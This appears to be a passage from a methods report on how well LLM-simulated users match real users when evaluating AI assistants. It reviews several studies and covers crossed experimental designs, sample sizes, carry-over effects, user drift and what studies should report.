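Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people. (This is a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who deliberately damaged simulators.) Participants typed their requests to an agent running on GPT-5.2 in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people on each task. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

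The assistants matched closely but not perfectly. The participants' chat window also showed some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, whereas a τ-bench simulator normally receives only the agent's messages. The researchers used a language model to discard sessions in which people played their assigned role badly, which probably made the remaining participants look more like simulators that follow their instructions.

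For each behaviour, the similarity between simulated and real users is

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) ÷ (the sum of the two rates)

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and the GPT-4o simulator in 49.0%, which gives a similarity score of 48. The overall index combines such scores with measures of how well the simulator matched people's success rates and ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulated customers made the agent's work easier by giving more information at the start and complaining less.

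*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of these tasks with the same agent. They chose the 18 so that the agent's average success rate was 50% when GPT-4o played the customer. With American participants, it was 45.2%.

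This small overall difference becomes larger when tasks are grouped by how often the simulator succeeded. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulator had failed all five times, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. The average difference across all levels of difficulty was 15.1 percentage points.

Even a perfect simulator would have shown some difference, because the researchers used the same five runs to choose the tasks and to measure the simulator's success. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, and would then look harder than it is. Measuring success on a new set of simulated runs would remove this error.

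The result also depends on which people the simulator is compared with. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average differences from the simulator were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively.

Two groups that share an assistant can still receive different replies. The agent used polite expressions in 52.0% of its messages to simulated customers and 41.1% of its messages to people, probably because simulated customers were polite about twice as often. This is the mediation described earlier, in which users change the replies they then react to. A same-history comparison would show how much of the gap between the two groups remains when the replies are identical.

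*SimulatorArena* compares simulated users' ratings of assistants with people's ratings of the same assistants, using 909 conversations in which people worked on mathematics or wrote documents. The best simulators reached a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings on both tasks. But a rank correlation ignores constant errors, so it would still be 0.7 if every simulated rating were two points too high. The researchers then used the best simulators to rank 18 assistants. For any assistant that people had not rated, the ranking depends on the simulators reacting to it as people would.

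### Changing the assistant for one group only

Zhou and colleagues partly tested that assumption by running five of their simulators with a different agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not repeat the human study, so they compared these simulated customers with people who had used GPT-5.2.

| Simulator | Similarity index, GPT-5.2 agent | Similarity index, Gemini agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 79.1 |
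| GPT-5-mini | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 66.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.1 | 65.5 |

The second column shows the simulator gap with GPT-5.2, and the third shows the raw gap, which compares simulators and people who used different agents. The raw gap is smaller for four of the five simulators, so a researcher with only the raw gap would have overestimated how realistic those four were with GPT-5.2.

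The ranking of the simulators changed little, which supports using a single agent to separate good simulators from bad ones. However, the experiment can't show how closely any simulator matches the behaviour of people who use Gemini, because, as the researchers acknowledge, people might behave differently with another agent.

### The two-by-two crossed design

A crossed design includes the missing group. Real users talk to A or B, and so do simulated users. Suppose that a researcher collects 400 conversations of each kind, one per person, and counts those that contain at least one objection:

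| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real users | 20% | 30% |
| Simulated users | 26% | 31% |

All the quantities defined earlier follow by subtraction:

| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator gap with A | 26 − 20 | +6 | 0 to 12 |
| Simulator gap with B | 31 − 30 | +1 | −5 to 7 |
| Assistant effect on real users | 30 − 20 | +10 | 4 to 16 |
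| Assistant effect on simulated users | 31 − 26 | +5 | −1 to 11 |
| Interaction | 5 − 10 | −5 | −14 to 4 |

The simulator seems to match real users almost perfectly with B, but it shows only half of the change that B causes in them. The interaction measures this failure and is the least certain number in the table. The data are compatible with a simulator that barely reacts to the change of assistant and with one that reacts slightly too much, so the non-significant interaction does not show that the simulator reacts correctly.

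### Why the interaction needs more conversations

The interaction is hard to measure because it combines the random error in all four percentages. The assistant's main effect, its average effect on real and simulated users, also uses all four, but averaging halves the error. Halving the error takes four times as much data, so measuring an interaction takes four times as many conversations as measuring a main effect of the same size.

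Interactions are also often smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting one at the usual 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed in each of the four groups is

n = 7.85 × V ÷ d²

where d is the size of the interaction and V is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the four groups, with p the share of conversations that contain an objection. In the example, V is 0.776 and d is 0.05, so n is about 2,440. For the main effect, V is divided by four and d is 0.075 (the average of 10 and 5 points), so n is about 270. The experiment therefore needs about 9,750 conversations to detect the interaction and 1,080 to detect the main effect, a ninefold difference.

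Simulated conversations cost less than real ones, so a researcher can run far more of them. Running an almost unlimited number reduces the real conversations needed to detect the interaction from about 4,870 to 2,320. That number can't fall further unless the researcher can reduce the variation among real users.

### PRISM-X: the same people with four assistants

Having each person use every assistant reduces this variation. PRISM-X, by Kirk and colleagues, did this with 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated AI models in an earlier study. All four assistants were based on Llama models. One was a standard version, one was trained on the whole group's past ratings, and one was also adapted to each person's ratings. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt.

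Each person held four rounds of conversation, on topics such as their values or emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent one opening message to all four assistants, then continued with each for as long as they liked, though the session had to last at least two minutes. The assistants appeared side by side in random positions, under anonymous labels. GPT-4o then played a simulated twin of each participant, based on the person's profile, in conversations with the same four assistants.

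The table compares two kinds of difference in users' behaviour, which a language model scored from 1 to 10.

| User behaviour | Lowest and highest average across assistants, real users | Real users, average | Simulated twins, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering the assistant | No significant difference | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating it as a friend | No significant difference | 2.22 | 4.43 |
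| Revealing personal information | 2.48 to 2.63 | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Writing naturally | 7.23 to 7.33 | 7.28 | 2.27 |

The simulator gaps were far larger than the assistant effects. People wrote slightly more to the individually adapted assistant, by about 13 characters on a base of 181, and sent it 0.1 more messages per conversation. Kirk and colleagues conclude that user behaviour depends largely on the person rather than the model.

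That conclusion may not extend to assistants that differ more than these four, which were closely related and all received the same opening message from each person. A technical fault spoiled the first reply in about 3% of conversations, and people then sent 0.35 fewer messages, more than three times the largest difference between the assistants. The faults were probably largely unrelated to who the user was, so this is reasonable evidence that a bad enough reply changes behaviour.

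The twins also seemed to react to the assistants differently from people. When an assistant treated the user more like a friend, people treated it slightly more like a friend in their next message, but twins did not. This suggests that the effect of an assistant's warmth depends on whether the user is a person or a twin, though nobody randomised the warmth of individual replies. People and twins reacted about equally to flattery. The study can't compare when people and twins end a conversation, because each twin had to send as many messages as the real person had.

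The twins ranked the four assistants in the same overall order as people did, but identified a person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. They also favoured whichever assistant came first in their prompt, ranking it best 44.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the last. People showed only a slight preference for the last position. The order was random, so this bias didn't favour any one assistant, but with a fixed order it would have looked like a large difference between assistants.

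### Randomising people or conversations

A researcher can assign each person to one assistant or assign an assistant separately for each conversation. The second option is usually more efficient, because people differ so much. In PRISM-X, differences between people accounted for 54% of the variance in how much they wrote, perhaps partly because each opening message went to all four assistants. With that much variation, detecting a 13-character difference between two assistants would take about 4,900 people if each had one conversation, but only about 1,130 if each had one conversation with each assistant.

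The disadvantage is carry-over from one assistant to the next. Suppose 20% of people object in a first conversation with A and 30% in a first conversation with B. In second conversations, 24% object with A, because people who have just used B remain wary, and 28% object with B, because people who have just used A are more trusting. The difference between the assistants is 10 points in the first conversations and 4 points in the second, and pooling them gives 7.

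Randomising the order lets the researcher detect carry-over but doesn't remove it. The researcher can recover the 10 points by analysing only first conversations, but this discards half the data. In PRISM-X, carry-over could begin almost immediately, because people saw replies from all four assistants before writing their second message. That design is good for finding out which assistant people prefer, but less suitable for measuring how they would behave with only one.

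When each person stays with one assistant, as in the month-long trials of assistant style, the analysis has to account for repeated conversations from the same person. If 54% of the variance lies between people, ten conversations with one person provide about as much information as 1.7 conversations with different people.

### Why assigning simulated users is not enough

Random assignment offers less protection with simulated users, because the model simulating them may infer their unstated traits from the assistant's replies. Lin and colleagues call the resulting change user drift.

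Suppose that half of all users are impatient and object in 40% of conversations, while the patient half object in 10%, whichever assistant they use. In a randomised experiment with real users, they object to each assistant in 25% of conversations. Now suppose that a simulator plays each type of user perfectly, but a terse assistant leads it to play an impatient user 70% of the time and a chatty assistant only 30% of the time. The simulated users object in 31% of conversations with the terse assistant and 19% with the chatty one, so the simulated experiment shows a difference of 12 percentage points even though the choice of assistant has no effect on real users' objections.

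Lin and colleagues express the problem as a difference between two averages:

- Real experiment: the sum, over all types of user, of (share of this type) × (its response to this assistant)
- Simulated experiment: the sum, over all types of user, of (share of this type given this assistant) × (its response to this assistant)

They argue that models learn this link from ordinary text, where people's traits influence what happens to them. In a randomised experiment, the assistant's manner gives no information about the user until the user has reacted to it.

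Their check is to ask simulated users about traits that the assistant could not have changed, then compare the answers under the two conditions:

drift = ½ × the sum, over all answers, of the difference between the two shares

In the invented example, a question about patience would reveal a drift of 0.4, but questions about race or citizenship might reveal none. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the questions concern traits that affect the outcome. Small samples also produce some apparent drift by chance.

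The researchers then tried to reduce the drift by fixing more of each user's traits in advance. They asked the simulated user about a trait under both conditions, picked one of the answers at random, added it to the user's description in both conditions and ran the experiment again. This reduced drift for most models in an opinion survey and for many in conversations about books and films, but hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B. Questions closely related to the experiment worked better than questions about general traits such as income and education, which sometimes increased drift at first.

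Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same problem in simulated shopping experiments and warned against fixing traits in this way. Mentioning a trait in the prompt can give it an unnatural influence on the simulated person's decision. They proposed telling the model how the experiment works, so that it has less reason to infer anything from the treatment. When testing an assistant, researchers might explain in the prompt that a coin toss chose which version would reply. But real users don't normally know this, and knowing it could change how the simulated user behaves.

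### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Drift is one reason a simulator that gives realistic answers may still get effects wrong. In Li and Ji's study of climate messages, described earlier, giving the models examples of similar people's answers made individual predictions more accurate. But for environmental behaviour, as opposed to attitudes, it raised the error in Gemini's estimated effects from 16.4 to 36.7 points and in Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2.

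A different prompt, which made the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then their actions, made the estimated effects more accurate in eight of nine cases. Its individual predictions improved in some cases and worsened in others, so a researcher choosing by realism would not have consistently picked it. Two further experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, also showed no consistent relationship between how realistic the answers were and how accurate the estimated effects were.

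The models also linked attitudes to actions too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in one model's ordinary simulations. If user simulators have the same flaw, they may leave whenever they are dissatisfied, while many real users complain and stay. A test that checked only the simulators' complaints would not detect this.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) provides more encouraging evidence. It compared people with simulations built from their own interviews and survey answers. Across five social science experiments, the simulated and real effect sizes correlated at 0.92. However, the simulated effects were too large, and simulations built from much less information had a similar correlation. With only five experiments, whose true effects ranged from almost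 nothing to very large, a high correlation shows that the simulations could tell large effects from small ones, but not that they could measure the modest effects typical of changes between assistants.

### Combining simulations with some human data

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) recommend using human data to correct the simulation's errors instead of trying to prove that simulated people can replace real ones. In this report's terms, the assistant effect on real users equals the effect on simulated users minus the interaction. A researcher can estimate the effect on simulated users from many simulated conversations, and the interaction from a smaller experiment with people and their simulated twins.

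The better each twin predicts its own person, the fewer people this method needs. If the correlation between their results is r, the best possible correction reduces the number of people needed by a share of r², which is 49% for a correlation of 0.7 and 4% for a correlation of 0.2. The twins in PRISM-X predicted individual preferences poorly, so the reduction there would probably have been small. The estimate would still be valid, because it relies on people to determine the size of the correction.

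### What to report and which design to use

Readers can judge whether a comparison confuses users with assistants if the study reports the following for each group of users:

- The exact version of the assistant, including its tools and interface
- The system prompt, or at least whether it was the same for every group
- The dates of the conversations
- The source of any conversation histories, including which assistant wrote the earlier replies
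- The length and style of the replies, such as how often the assistant asked questions, disagreed or refused

The last item is useful even when the assistant is the same, because it can reply differently to real and simulated users.

Many questions don't need a full crossed experiment. The table gives the cheapest design that can answer each one.

| Question | Cheapest adequate design |
| --- | --- |
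| Does a simulator react to A's replies as A's users do? | Same-history comparison using A's logs |
| Do whole simulated conversations with A resemble real ones? | Run the simulator with the same version of A and compare with A's logs |
| Which simulator best imitates B's users? | Run every simulator with B and compare with a sample of real conversations with B |
| How would B answer the requests that A receives now? | Have B write new replies in A's recent logs |
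| Which assistant do people prefer? | Show people both, in random positions |
| Does B change what people do in their first conversation with it? | Assign people to A or B at random, with one conversation each |
| Does B change people's habits or make them leave? | Assign people to A or B at random and keep them there for weeks |
| Can a simulator predict the effect of replacing A with B? | Crossed design, with people assigned at random and a check for user drift |
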